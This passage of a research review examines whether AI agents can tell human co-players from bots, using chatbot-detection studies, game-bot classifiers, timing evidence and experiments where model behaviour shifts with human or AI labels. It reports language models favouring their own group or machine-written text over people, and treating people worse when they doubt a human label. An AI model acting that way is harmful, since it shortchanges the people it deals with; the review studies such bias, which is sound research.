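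In a 2026 study in *Scientific Reports*, researchers in Mainz asked 70 people and seven chatbots to write short texts in German answering prompts such as "Describe yourself", according to Nautilus' *We Attribute Personalities to Chatbots, Even When We Know Better* (2026). Human judges correctly identified whether a person or a chatbot had written a text 83% of the time, and AI judges 67%. Asharq Al-Awsat's *هل يمتلك الذكاء الاصطناعي شخصية؟* reports that half of the 140 texts came from people and half from chatbots, so an unequal mix didn't distort these figures. The models were old, such as GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Llama 3. The human judges had noticed that the chatbots wrote longer and more stilted texts, and they were less accurate when the researchers compared texts of similar length.

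The AI judges in the German study weren't very good at recognising their own writing either. This somewhat eases Watt's worry that a machine might have inside knowledge of a system identical to itself, at least for models of that age.

### What the accuracy figures leave out

Simple accuracy can be misleading when a test has unequal numbers of humans and AIs. Balanced accuracy corrects for this. In the speech test, two-thirds of the dialogues had an artificial speaker, so a judge that always answered "machine" would have scored 67%, better than Gemini's 63%. In *Judging the Judges*, 64% of the games had an AI witness, which lowered GPT-4o's accuracy because it tended to answer "human".

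| Study and judge | Humans identified | AIs identified | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *When machines judge humanness*: seven models asking questions | 88% | 3% | 53% | 45% |
| Rathi and colleagues (2025): GPT-4o reading | 92% | 25% | 49% | 58% |
| Rathi and colleagues (2025): people reading | 73% | 53% | 60% | 63% |
| Li and colleagues: average of nine models listening | 62% | 36% | 45% | 49% |
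| Li and colleagues: Gemini 2.5 Pro listening | 58% | 65% | 63% | 61% |
| Li and colleagues: people listening | 70% | 74% | 73% | 72% |

(For the speech test, the third column averages the results for voice systems and text-to-speech dialogues.)

With the correction, the nine audio models performed at chance on average rather than below it, and GPT-4o showed some ability to tell humans from AIs despite scoring 49%. Much of that ability may have come from recognising ELIZA, a simple 1960s chatbot included among the witnesses, which GPT-4o identified 84% of the time. People still did better than the models in both studies.

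### Why do the results disagree?

Opus 4.6 picked the human in 78% of pairs, while the Paris judges had a balanced accuracy of 45%. Part of the difference comes from whether a judge compares two witnesses or assesses one. Hager and colleagues found that GPTZero was right 77% of the time when it judged one conversation at a time and 89% of the time when it chose the more human-looking of two. A judge comparing two witnesses only has to rank them, but a judge assessing one must also decide where to draw the line between human and AI.

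Signal detection theory, a statistical account of how observers tell two kinds of input apart, can convert one score to the other. Suppose a judge gives every witness a score for how human it seems. The scores of humans and AIs follow normal distributions with the same spread, and their averages are d standard deviations apart. If Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and the judge draws its line in the best place, then

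accuracy on single conversations = Φ(d/2)

accuracy on pairs = Φ(d/√2).

GPTZero's 77% accuracy on single conversations implies that d is about 1.5, which predicts 86% on pairs, close to the actual 89%. By the same conversion, Opus 4.6's 78% on pairs corresponds to about 71% on single conversations, and its 59% on pairs against personas corresponds to about 56%. The single-conversation figures are more relevant to the company because its agent meets one partner at a time. At 56% accuracy, the agent would show only about an eighth of the treatment gap it would show if it always knew what its partner was.

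But the form of the question can't explain the Paris result. Those judges rated AIs as more human than people on average, so if asked to choose between the two, they would probably have picked the AI as the human more than half the time.

Personas don't explain the difference in results either. They made detection harder in both experiments, but the Paris judges also missed 46 of the 49 AIs that had only a brief instruction, while Opus 4.6 correctly judged 96% of the pairs in which the AI had no persona. Without the pairs that contained ELIZA, which it always recognised, its score would still be about 95%.

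The Paris judges could ask questions, which should have helped them, though it seems to help people only slightly. *Judging the Judges* found that interrogators were right 64% of the time, compared with 60% for people from the same population who only read the transcripts, a difference that could be due to chance. The 2024 test found a gap of 16 percentage points, but its interrogators and readers came from different populations. Readers also benefit from other people's questions designed to expose a machine, and Hager and colleagues point out that their transcripts may therefore contain more clues than an ordinary conversation. The company's agent will mostly see messages about whether to cooperate, which makes its task harder than any of these tests.

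The age of the judge seems a better explanation. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 are newer than every AI witness in the Inverse Turing Bench, and Hager and colleagues suggest that they may have been trained on those witnesses' output. In Paris, the judges and the AIs they had to identify were the same models. The benchmark's older judges fit this pattern. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are older than GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o, scored 40% and 48%, and Opus 4.1, released a few months after the Paris judges, scored 60%. In the 2024 test, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 judged witnesses of their own generation and were right only 31% and 36% of the time.

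These results can't show whether newer models are better at detecting AIs in general or only at detecting older AIs. Finding out would require testing new judges on new witnesses, as Hager and colleagues recommend. The difference matters to the company because its agent will probably play against bots about as new as itself. If newer judges do better mostly because they are familiar with older models, 71% is too optimistic, but if they are better in general, later models may already outperform Opus 4.6.

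### Counting probabilities instead of reading

GPTZero, the best judge in the Inverse Turing Bench, is a statistical detector and doesn't interpret the conversation as a language-model judge does. Statistical detectors rely on the fact that language models write by choosing one token (a word or part of a word) at a time according to its probability. Text to which a model assigns high probability is therefore more likely to have come from a model. Hager and colleagues contrast this with semantic detection, in which a judge considers whether the witness makes sense, reacts naturally and stays consistent.

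The two approaches fail on different witnesses. GPTZero did about as well with personas as without them, perhaps because a persona changes a message's content and tone more than its statistical pattern. But it was right only 59% of the time about ELIZA, which builds its replies from fixed rules and so doesn't write like a language model. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 recognised ELIZA every time. Combining the two methods might work better than using either alone, but Hager and colleagues leave that to future work.

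Not every statistical detector works on chat. DetectGPT makes small changes to a text that preserve its meaning, then uses a language model to measure how much less probable the text becomes. A large drop suggests a model wrote the original. DetectGPT's 46% result may be due to the small language model Hager and colleagues used to calculate the probabilities, or to the difficulty of applying the method to replies a few words long.

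GPTZero's success also raises doubts about what these tests measure. Watt proposed the inverted test to find out whether a machine understands minds as people do. Hager and colleagues note that if a program can beat human judges by calculating probabilities, a high score isn't good evidence of such understanding. This understanding doesn't matter to the company, because an agent can treat people differently whether it detects them by understanding minds or by calculating probabilities.

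An agent with software tools could send its partner's messages to a detector like GPTZero, and its own ability to spot a persona would then matter much less. It would be limited to GPTZero's score of 77% on single conversations, and it would repeat the detector's mistakes about people whose writing looks predictable. Tests of what an agent can detect should therefore give it the tools it will have in use.

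### The agent could just ask

All of these experiments except perhaps the German one made detection harder by stopping the AIs from identifying themselves. In trial runs for the speech study, the voice systems often volunteered that they were intelligent assistants. Li and colleagues gave them human roles, told them not to mention their identity, and removed the recordings in which they still did. An agent that deals with undisguised assistants may not need any skill at detection, because the assistants will tell it what they are.

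It can also ask. Suppose that people always say they are human, that a share q of AIs admit to being AIs, and that the agent believes whatever it hears. Then

balanced accuracy = (1 + q)/2.

Asking partners whether they are AIs is more accurate than Opus 4.6's estimated 71% if more than about 42% of AIs tell the truth. An admission is close to conclusive, since few people would claim to be a machine except as a joke. A denial is more informative the more often AIs answer truthfully. If half of all partners are AIs and 90% of those would admit it, a partner who claims to be human has a 9% chance of being an AI. If none would admit it, the chance remains 50%.

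The share of AIs that would admit to being AIs when asked depends on developers' and users' instructions, and may also depend on the law. Hager and colleagues cite Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act, which imposes transparency obligations on the providers and deployers of certain AI systems. In the Inverse Turing Bench, the persona prompt told witnesses never to reveal that they were AIs, so asking them would have achieved little.

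A tester who uses a language model as a human stand-in needs it to lie in the same way, and not every model does so readily. According to Инк, Claude at first refused to pose as a human in the Paris experiment and agreed only after the researchers explained that it was for a study. If a stand-in refuses to say it is human when the company's agent asks, the refusal will reveal that it is an AI, however much slang its other messages contain.

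## What do moves and timing give away?

An agent that can't ask whether its co-player is human, or can't trust the answer, can still watch how the co-player plays. In some games, programs can tell people from bots by their moves alone, with about 90% balanced accuracy. However, the programs that do this well have usually learned from labelled games involving one or two particular bots, and people play differently when they know their opponent is a machine. Timing can add evidence, but many language-model agents never receive timing data.

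### People and bots in a war game

Świechowski and Ślęzak tried to distinguish human players from bots in *Tactical Troops: Anthracite Shift*, a commercial war game. Two players take turns moving up to four soldiers each around a map, and win mainly by eliminating the other side. The bot gives each soldier an order, such as attacking or defending a place, then runs about 30,000 rounds of simulation per turn to decide how to carry out the orders.

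In an initial study, a program received 20 summary figures for each match. It learned from 800 matches and had 68% accuracy on 200 others, with an F1 score of 0.58. The F1 score combines precision (the share of players labelled human who really are) with recall (the share of humans that the program finds):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Świechowski and Ślęzak then built a neural network that received far more information. Its input was six maps and ten running figures per player for each of the last 250 states of the match, in order. The maps showed obstacles, rooftops, teleporters, the places worth controlling, and the position and health of each side's soldiers. The figures included damage dealt, grenades thrown and damage done to the player's own side. Convolutional layers, which pick out patterns in images, processed the maps, and recurrent layers, which carry information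 from one step to the next, processed the sequence. Świechowski and Ślęzak also tested each part on its own.

| Network | Reported F1 | Precision for humans | Recall for humans | F1 for humans alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both parts | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Recurrent part, with the running figures | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Convolutional part, with the maps | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.59 |

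The reported F1 is meant to average the scores for humans and bots, but the 0.59 doesn't seem to. Bots were so common in the data that the convolutional network's score for them must have been close to 1, which would make the average about 0.79. The last column gives the F1 for humans alone, which is a fairer comparison. On that measure, the running figures still distinguish humans from bots much better than the maps do, and adding the maps helps a little.

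Probability theory would predict that a sequence of states gives away more than a snapshot, but comparing the two partial networks doesn't isolate that effect, because they also received different kinds of information. A player's total friendly fire might be revealing even if the network saw it only once, at the end of the match. To isolate the value of the sequence, somebody would have to give one network the final figures and another the same figures turn by turn. The improvement from 0.58 to 0.92 doesn't isolate it either, because the later network also learned from about 75,000 matches instead of 800.

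Friendly fire may well have been one of the clues. Świechowski and Ślęzak describe a match in which the bot had two soldiers left and its opponent had one. One of the bot's soldiers stood in the other's line of fire, but the bot shot anyway, killed both its own soldier and the enemy, and won. People rarely do this, even when it works. Two of the ten running figures measure the damage a player does to its own side.

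### Few humans and only one bot

Of the 93,195 matches in the data, 89,667 had a bot on both sides, 2,190 had a person against a bot, and 1,338 had two people. Only 3.8% of matches included a human, so overall accuracy is useless as a measure, and precision understates how well the network tells people from bots. With so many bots, a precision of 0.87 means the network misclassified fewer than 1% of them as people. Its balanced accuracy was therefore about 90%, and with equal numbers of people and bots, about 99% of the players it classified as human would be human.

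A more serious problem is that a few thousand matches may not represent how people in general play. Świechowski and Ślęzak also split the data by match, so someone who played several matches could have appeared in both the training and test data. The network might then have recognised that person's habits.

Every bot in the data used the same method, so the network may have learned to recognize that method rather than bots in general. It could also have relied on match length, because Świechowski and Ślęzak padded matches of fewer than 250 states with zeros. The padding would help identify bots if they tended to finish sooner or later than people. They cite a 74% success rate at telling people from bots in *Ms. Pac-Man*, but warn against comparing results across games, partly because a very weak or very strong bot is easy to spot in any game.

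### How people walk

Even the way a player walks to a destination can reveal that it is a machine. In *Navigation Turing Test (NTT)*, Devlin, Georgescu and colleagues (2021) recorded people and two reinforcement-learning agents crossing a large 3D game map to reach one of 16 goals, which took people about 26 seconds. They trained six classifiers on these journeys and tested them on journeys by people who were not in the training data. Accuracy ranged from 58% to 85%.

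The two best classifiers received only the player's coordinates. One was recurrent and could use the order of the positions, while the other classified each position separately and took a majority vote over the journey. Both scored 85%, so the order made no difference here. The second classifier can only have learned which parts of the map people and agents tended to pass through, which would not help on a different map.

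Human judges also watched pairs of videos and picked the one they thought showed a person. They were right 84% of the time against one agent and 77% against the other. The best classifiers probably did better than the average judge, because their 85% accuracy on single journeys corresponds to about 93% on pairs, by the conversion used earlier for chat transcripts. These classifiers were much worse at predicting which of the two agents people would find more human-like.

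In *Human-Like Navigation Behavior*, Colbert and Saeedi (2022) compared the overall pattern of two players' movements instead of training a classifier. They cut each player's path into short stretches and shifted every stretch to the same starting point to remove information about location. They then measured the distance between a random sample of one player's stretches and a random sample of the other's, and compared it with the distance between samples drawn from both players' stretches combined. If the players move alike, the two distances are about the same. At one setting of the test, the resulting similarity score is about 90% for identical players and falls towards 0% as their movements diverge.

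The two agents in Devlin and colleagues' data scored about 20% and 9% for similarity to people, while two random halves of the human recordings scored 90% when compared with each other. Colbert and Saeedi then built a maze game in which players collected tokens and avoided enemies. A scripted bot that followed a ready-made map of walkable areas scored 0%. But a reinforcement-learning agent scored 74% to 78%, depending on the length of the stretches compared, which made it about as similar to the human players as the two of them were to each other (69% to 79%).

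The comparison includes only two people and slightly favors the agent, because Colbert and Saeedi pooled both people's movements, which cover a wider range than either person's alone. Still, the same measure easily distinguished the scripted bot from people and could barely distinguish the learning agent from them.

### Removing the clues

Developers can remove many of these differences without training an agent on human play. In *Navigates Like Me*, Milani, Juliani and colleagues (2023) saw in videos of Devlin and colleagues' agents that the agents swung the camera wildly, bumped into walls and sometimes moved too slowly. They trained a new agent with a small penalty for each fault and let it turn by finer angles. Each judge saw six pairs of videos. The median judge picked the human in 83% of pairs against either old agent, but only 50% against the new one.

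Milani and colleagues asked judges which video "navigates more like a human would in the real world", not which one a person controlled. A judge could therefore have spotted the human player and still thought the agent moved more naturally. A classifier could also use differences that judges don't notice, such as routes across the map.

When judges explained their choices, they mentioned smooth movement, heading purposefully for the goal and avoiding collisions. That last clue would have misled them about the scripted bot in Colbert and Saeedi's maze, which hit a wall 0.16 times per section, while the two people hit one 0.46 and 0.75 times and the learning agent 0.81 times. Yet bumping into walls had helped give away Devlin and colleagues' agents. An agent that learns a rule about collisions from one kind of bot could therefore mistake another kind for a human.

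Świechowski and Ślęzak's survey of human-like game AI lists other clues:

- Bots can react almost instantly and aim with pixel-perfect precision.
- In strategy games, they can command units all over the map at once.
- They rarely do anything pointless, whereas a person whose character leaves a trail of ice in *Diablo* might run around drawing shapes with it.
- In a competition based on the shooter *Unreal Tournament 2004*, bots gave themselves away by picking up items without looking at them, getting stuck on the scenery and repeating the same mistakes.

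Designers can also make a bot's play seem more human. A *Street Fighter* bot that adapted to its opponent's style scored 0.64 for human-likeness, close to the best human's 0.67, while ordinary bots scored roughly 0.3.

### What would imitation leave behind?

Training an AI on recordings of human play seems the obvious way to remove any remaining clues. The agents in the war-game and navigation studies weren't trained this way, so those studies can't show which clues would be left, but it's possible to work out which ones imitation should remove most easily.

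Recordings of human play include imprecise aim and aimless wandering, so a bot that imitates them well should copy both. It can also copy human reaction times if the recordings preserve the delay between an event and the player's response. Developers often make imitation harder by giving bots high-level commands such as "move to this point", while people press keys and move a mouse. A bot that uses those commands can choose the same destinations as people but still move differently on the way.

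Repeated mistakes are harder to copy because people learn during a game. Suppose that 40% of people who haven't yet fallen into a trap fall in when they meet it, but only 5% of those who have fallen in do so again. If everyone meets the trap twice, people fall in 33% of the time on average, but only 2% of them fall in both times. An imitator with no memory that matched the 33% average would fall in both times in 11% of games, more than five times as often as a person. To remove this clue, the imitator needs to remember its own mistakes and learn from them as a person would.

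Imitators can also miss the differences between people. Świechowski and Ślęzak expect an AI trained on games by the general population to play like an average of them. In the earlier example where 37% of people always cooperate and the rest never do, an imitator that cooperated at random 37% of the time would match the average but not any individual, and an agent that watched it for a few rounds would notice.

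In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a player's strategy can be a clue. *Playing Against the Machine* cites work by Kasberger and colleagues on Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. Their programs kept cooperation going partly by changing their move every round, whether or not the last round went well. People hardly ever use this strategy. Adapting too quickly might also be a clue, though a doubtful one. In *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, a language model needed 3.7 rounds to recover after its opponent switched strategy, while people needed 5.4. But the experiment included only ten people, and the paper claims elsewhere that the models were slower.

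### People play differently against machines

All of these clues depend on people playing the same way against any opponent, but in *Playing Against the Machine*, people's strategies differed depending on whether they faced a person or an AI (GPT-5.2). When they could chat before every round, an estimated 40% of those who faced a person played tit-for-tat and 15% always cooperated. Of those who faced the AI, an estimated 40% always cooperated and none played tit-for-tat.

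The opponent's behaviour may explain some of this difference. GPT-5.2 rarely defected first, so people had few chances to show whether they would retaliate. But the two groups already cooperated at different rates in the first round, before seeing any moves, so their beliefs about the opponent or the chat beforehand must have affected them.

This could badly mislead an agent that has learned from games between people that humans retaliate. Suppose it uses the probe described earlier, defecting once to see what happens. Tit-for-tat was the best description of GPT-5.2 in every version of the experiment, so GPT-5.2 would tend to retaliate and the agent would tend to mistake it for a person. People who know they're playing an AI may not retaliate, and the agent would then tend to mistake them for machines.

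Whether players can chat also changes how much a move reveals. Without chat, GPT-5.2 cooperated in the first round at least 98% of the time, while people did so 50% to 65% of the time. An opening defection was therefore at least 17 times as likely from a person as from GPT-5.2. An agent that started at even odds would be almost 95% sure it faced a human after seeing that one move. With chat before every round, 85% to 93% of people opened by cooperating, so many fewer revealed themselves by defecting.

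The same thing seems to happen in the game where players try to guess two-thirds of the average. In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (Barak and Costa-Gomes, 2025), 72 students played once against two other students and once against ChatGPT 3.5 and Claude 2. The average guess was 29 against students and 23 against the models. The share of students who guessed 0, the choice of fully rational players, rose from 4.2% to 15.3%. Most of those who guessed 0 against the models said they expected the models to reason their way to 0, and some expected them to cooperate by all choosing the same number, but both models chose 50.

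Part of this shift may come from practice, since the students always played the models last. Most of them had also played against other students late in a series of similar games, after they had time to think. Among these students, the average guess fell by only 4 points, which could be due to chance. Guesses of 0 still became more common, though the evidence for that was also weaker than in the full group.

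Suppose a machine guesses 0 half the time. A guess of 0 is then about 12 times as likely from the machine as from a person who thinks they're playing people, but only about 3 times as likely as from a person who thinks they're playing language models. To interpret a move correctly, the agent therefore needs to know what its co-player thinks the agent is. If the company tells its human participants that they're playing an AI, that could make them easier or harder for the agent to identify.

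### What can an agent know about time?

People and machines may also differ in how quickly they reply, how fast they type, and when they are active. But an agent can use these differences only if it receives timing information, which language-model agents often don't. Software sends the model the conversation so far, and a message that took two seconds looks the same as one that took two hours unless the software adds timestamps or gives the agent a clock to check. The company can remove this evidence by leaving the times out, but the agent it tests would then have less information than one that gets timestamps in real use.

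A reinforcement-learning policy in a real-time game usually receives a new observation many times a minute, even when its co-player does nothing. Devlin and colleagues' agents acted about 210 times in 50 seconds, or roughly once every quarter of a second. A policy running at that speed could measure a co-player's delay to the nearest quarter of a second by counting steps, if it had some memory or its observations included the recent past. In a turn-based game, a policy that runs only on its own turn can't count steps while it waits, and neither can the language model. Świechowski and Ślęzak's network reached 90% balanced accuracy without receiving response times.

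Timestamps could be very informative when an agent does receive them. Suppose that bots typically reply in 4 seconds and people in 12, and that the logarithm of the reply time follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 for both. The two means are then ln 3, or about 1.1, standard deviations apart. By the formula used earlier for single conversations, an agent could identify the co-player from one reply with 71% balanced accuracy. If replies are independent, the separation grows with the square root of their number, so four replies would give 86%. The actual figure would be lower because a slow typist is slow all through the game, which means real replies aren't independent.

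Unusually fast replies are the strongest evidence that a co-player is artificial. Nobody can type a detailed 150-word message in five seconds, although a person could paste one. A slow reply is much weaker evidence of a human, because a machine can wait before answering and some models take a long time to reply anyway. *Playing Against the Machine* gave people 120 seconds per round to chat with GPT-5.2 but only 40 seconds to chat with each other, to allow for delays in processing and sending the model's messages. An agent that assumed slow co-players were human could have been wrong there. Such delays depend on the servers, the connection and how much reasoning the model does before it answers, so they can vary for the same model.

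A difference in procedure can also reveal the co-player's type. If an agent knew that chats with one type lasted up to 120 seconds and chats with the other up to 40, it could tell the types apart by the time limit alone, without learning anything about how people or machines behave.

### An outside classifier isn't a player

If a classifier can separate people from bots, their play contains evidence of what they are, but an agent playing against them may not use it. Świechowski and Ślęzak's network was trained only to tell humans from bots, using tens of thousands of labelled examples. A playing agent usually has no labels and a different task, and it has to choose its moves during the match, when it has seen only part of the evidence.

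Researchers can test whether an agent picks up the evidence by recording its internal state while it plays known humans and known machines, then training a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict the co-player's type from that state. If the probe also works on co-players outside its training data, the agent's internal state contains information about their type.

Even this wouldn't prove that the agent distinguishes humans from machines. An agent that plays tit-for-tat needs to remember only its partner's last move. At the cooperation rates used earlier for GPT-3.5 and people, a probe that read this memory would identify the partner's type with 64% balanced accuracy. Changing the memory would also change the agent's next move, even though the agent has no representation of the partner's type. To rule this out, researchers would need to compare the agent's state after humans and machines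 had made the same moves. With a tit-for-tat agent, the probe's accuracy would then fall to 50%. If accuracy stayed above 50%, the agent would be tracking something else about its partner, such as wording or response times.

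## Do agents treat a co-player differently when they believe it is human?

An agent that detects a human co-player may not treat it differently, so researchers usually test for a change in behaviour separately, by telling the agent whether its co-player is human or artificial. Many language models then behave differently, but the direction varies, and the effects can shrink or reverse when experimenters change the instructions. Even without labels, models can favour machines over people because of how machines write. No known experiment shows an agent working out that its co-player was human and then playing differently because of it.

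### Fair to humans, unfair to other agents

Wang and colleagues provide the clearest sign that a human label can improve an agent's behaviour. They had 64 agents, all running on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, divide points between pairs of recipients. Each agent played a student in a group and knew nothing about the recipients except their groups.

In each trial, an agent chose one of 13 columns, each of which set the points two recipients would get. The agent received nothing. In one version, column 1 gave 18 points to a member of the agent's own group and 6 to an outsider, while column 7 gave each 12, so choosing a low-numbered column favoured the agent's own group. Two other versions varied how many points the outsider lost through this favouritism.

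| What the outsider loses for each point the insider gains | Average column, outsiders described as agents | Average column, outsiders described as human | Average column, both recipients from the same group |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 2 points | 4.67 | 6.73 | 6.70 to 6.86 |
| 1 point | 4.17 | 6.72 | 6.84 to 6.91 |
| About half a point | 2.84 | 6.95 | 6.47 to 7.05 |

The allocators clearly favoured their own group over outsiders described as agents, but when the outsiders were described as human, the allocators chose much the same columns as they did for two members of one group. In the one-for-one version, an outsider received about 9.2 points on average if described as an agent and 11.7 if described as human. When Wang and colleagues swapped the two rows of payoffs, the agents favoured their own group by choosing high columns instead, so they weren't just picking low numbers.

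The favouritism is unsurprising. Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2024), in *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, gave 77 language models sentence openings such as "We are" to complete. Nearly all the base models, which had not been trained to follow instructions, wrote favourably about "us" and unfavourably about "them", as did some of the instruction-trained models.

Wang and colleagues think the favouritism disappeared because the model has learned a norm of treating people well, which applies only when it believes a person is present. That fits the results, but the two conditions also differed in how the 64 agents were grouped. The experimenters split them into two equal groups when only agents were present, but put all 64 in one group in the human condition, so the group boundary no longer divided them from each other. Mentioning humans may also have made the model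 more careful in general.

The "human" recipients existed only as a description. They never spoke or acted, so the agents had no behavior from which to infer their type. The experiment shows how one small model responds when it is told a recipient's type.

### When the agents doubt the label

Wang and colleagues then undermined the agents' belief that the other group was human, while the task still described it as human, and the favouritism returned. In the mildest condition it was slight and faded over the trials. The agents chose average columns of 6.53, 6.38 and 6.16, against baselines of about 7. In the strongest condition the averages were 6.02, 2.88 and 2.22, the last of which is lower than the 2.84 that the agents chose when the outsiders were openly agents. The bias stayed small throughout when each point of favouritism took about two points from the outsider. A safeguard that protected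 the belief brought the averages back to between 6.70 and 6.96.

The same label led to different treatment depending on whether the agents believed it. This is good evidence for distinguishing the label from the agents' belief in it, as Perrault and Wilder recommend. It is weaker evidence about how agents treat humans and AIs. The agents may have gone back to favouring their own group because nothing real seemed at stake, rather than because the recipients now seemed to be machines.

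The result is a problem for the company, because its agent isn't told whether a co-player is human. If that agent had the same preferences, it would treat people fairly only when it recognised them as people. If it mistook three people in ten for machines, those three would each receive 9.2 points instead of 11.7 in the one-for-one version of the task, even though the agent was not biased against humans.

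### Playing differently without treating people worse

A change in behaviour doesn't always hurt or help the co-player. In a game where players try to guess two-thirds of the average guess, Kim's models guessed 20 against humans and 0 against other AIs. The students studied by Barak and Costa-Gomes averaged 29 against each other, and two-thirds of that is about 19. A model that guesses 20 against people is therefore predicting their play well, and the only harm to them is that they may lose the game.

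Seven of Kim's 28 models didn't fit this pattern, and most of them were old or small. GPT-3.5 Turbo typically guessed 50, Claude 3 Haiku 33, Claude 3.5 Haiku 22 and GPT-4.1 nano 0, whatever the prompt said about their opponents. Since 0 is the fully rational choice, a model can make that choice without adjusting to its opponents.

Kim's count overstates how many models ignored the difference between humans and AIs. Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite typically guessed 15 against humans and 3 against other AIs. Kim put it with the exceptions because its guess went back up to 15 against "AI models like you", which doesn't fit a theory of self-awareness. But it still treated humans and other AIs differently, so on that question it belongs with the majority.

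Labels also had little effect on how well models coordinated in the games run by Ballestero and colleagues. The games in this section suggest that a human label matters when a model has reason to think people will act differently or deserve different treatment. Models have such a reason in the guessing game, because their training data includes reports that people guess high. They may have none in a game that only rewards naming the same city.

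### An effect that shrank with the wording

How far can anyone trust a result from one set of prompts? Long and Teplica (2025), in *The AI in the Mirror*, provide a warning, although they compared an AI label with a same-model label and didn't test a human one. They had GPT-4o play Claude Sonnet 4, and Llama 4 Maverick play Qwen3 235B, in a public goods game of 20 rounds. Each round, both players receive 10 points and choose how many to put into a common pot. The pot grows by a factor of 1.6 and the players split it equally:

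points gained = (10 − own contribution) + 1.6 × (total contributions) / 2.

If one player contributes 8 points and the other 2, the first gains 10 and the second gains 16. A player gets back only 0.8 of each point it contributes, so a selfish player contributes nothing. But each player gains 16 if both contribute everything, compared with only 10 if neither contributes.

Long and Teplica told each model either that it was playing "another AI agent" or, falsely, that it was playing itself. They also told it to prioritise the collective good, its own payoff, or neither, and ran 100 games for every combination. In this first experiment, telling a model that it was playing itself changed its average contribution by up to 4.2 points out of 10. Apart from Llama, models with collective instructions tended to contribute less when playing a supposed copy, and models with selfish instructions tended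 to contribute more.

Long and Teplica then ran the experiment again with reworded prompts. They no longer asked the models to write out their reasoning before each move or reminded them each round who they were playing. The table gives the change in contribution when both players had selfish instructions.

| Model | Original prompts | Reworded prompts, no reasoning or reminders |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | +2.98 | +0.15 |
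| Claude Sonnet 4 | +3.25 | +0.53 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | +1.96 | −0.47 |
| Qwen3 235B | +2.64 | −0.63 |

Across the 36 combinations of model and instructions, the average size of the change fell from 1.8 points to 0.4. The change was under 1 point in 34 combinations and reversed direction in 14, though not all of these differences were statistically significant.

Because Long and Teplica changed three things at once, it is unclear which one mattered. The reminders are a plausible cause. In its written reasoning, Sonnet 4 sometimes treated them as a hint to reconsider its strategy, and in one game it referred to "the SEVENTH reminder" about the rules and its opponent. If the reminders made the model suspicious, some of the original effect came from repeating the label rather than from its meaning.

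Even the small differences that remained may not be due to the label. The reworded prompts told a model either that it was playing "against another AI", with references to "your opponent", or that it was playing "with" a model of the same name. The words "against" and "opponent" could make a model less cooperative whoever it is playing.

The effect also depended on the game. In the two-player games with the original prompts, Qwen3 with collective instructions contributed 2 to 3 points less when it thought it was playing itself. When Long and Teplica had four real copies of Qwen3 play together, the copies that knew they were playing themselves contributed more in the first five rounds than the copies that thought they were playing other AI agents.

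*Benevolent Dictators?* (2025) also points out that many studies of language models in a simpler game, where one player alone decides how to split some money, ignore how sensitive the results are to slight changes in the prompt. It proposes repeating each experiment with several neutral wordings.

The company should therefore test a sample of wordings, much as it tests a sample of games. Suppose that the effect of a human label varies between equally reasonable wordings with a standard deviation of 1 point. A test with a single wording can't reliably reveal a true average effect of half a point, however many thousands of games it includes. Averaging over 16 independent wordings would reduce the standard error from this source to a quarter of a point. Null results are also affected, since a single wording can hide an effect as easily as create one. Kim used only one wording for each type of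 opponent, so the exact size of the gap between 20 and 0 is less certain than the 4,200 trials suggest.

### When models know who wrote a text

Outside games, labels can strongly affect how models judge other people's work. *The human-authorship halo* (Haverals and Martin, 2025) used Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a 1947 book that retells one anecdote in 99 styles. GPT-4 wrote its own versions of 30 of these exercises, and 13 language models and 556 people then judged whether Queneau's or GPT-4's version better matched the intended style.

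Without labels, the models chose GPT-4's passage 49.4% of the time. They chose it 29.8% of the time when the labels were correct and 64.1% of the time when the labels were swapped, so that it appeared to be the human passage. The label alone therefore moved the models' choices by about 34 percentage points, compared with about 14 for people.

Part of this could have been respect for Queneau, who is a famous author, but the pattern persisted when Haverals and Martin used the plain labels "AI-authored" and "Human-authored", and even when they credited the AI text to "an award-winning AI". When they repeated the experiment with texts by 14 models, the label still shifted the models' choices by about 26 points.

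Wang and colleagues' agents also behaved better towards recipients they believed to be human, but the two results may have unrelated causes. People have often written that machine-made art is hollow, and a model can learn that opinion without learning anything about how to share points with people. The company can't infer from either result whether its agent will cooperate more with humans in a Prisoner's Dilemma.

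### Favouring machines without noticing them

When nobody labels the texts, models can show the opposite preference. Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, asked language models to recommend one of two products, two scientific papers or two films. Both options were the same item, one described by a person and the other by a language model. The experiment covered 109 products, 100 papers and 250 films. GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 3.1, Mixtral and Qwen2.5 both wrote descriptions and chose between them. Laurito and colleagues also asked 13 human research assistants to choose, without telling them who had written each description.

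| Items | GPT-4's text: chosen by models | GPT-4's text: chosen by people | GPT-3.5's text: chosen by models | GPT-3.5's text: chosen by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products | 89% | 36% | 66% | 29% |
| Papers | 78% | 61% | 60% | 49% |
| Films | 70% | 58% | 56% | 57% |

The models' real taste may be stronger than these figures suggest, because models often choose by position, such as whichever description comes first. Laurito and colleagues showed each pair in both orders, which stops this habit from favouring either writer but pulls the result towards 50%. If a model chooses by position in a share s of cases and picks the AI text in a share p of the rest, then

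observed share = s/2 + (1 − s) × p.

In the paper's example, a model that picks the first option 80% of the time, and the AI text in 90% of the remaining cases, appears to favour AI text only 58% of the time.

None of this requires a model to recognise that a machine wrote the text, and Laurito and colleagues neither assumed nor tested such recognition. Suppose an agent likes tidy writing, and 80% of machines' messages are tidy compared with 30% of people's. It chooses the tidier of two messages, or picks at random if they are equally tidy. When comparing a machine's message with a person's, it will find the machine's tidier in 0.8 × 0.7 = 56% of pairs and also choose the machine's in half of the 38% that tie, for a total of 75%. The agent behaves as if it preferred machines, but a person who wrote tidily would do just as well. Like the agent that plays tit-for-tat, it treats people and machines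 differently without any belief about who is human.

The models favoured AI writing, whereas the models in Haverals and Martin's experiment marked writing down when it was labelled as AI-generated. This is weak evidence that the models were not identifying the author and then choosing on that basis, because the tasks and models differed.

### Perhaps the machines just wrote better

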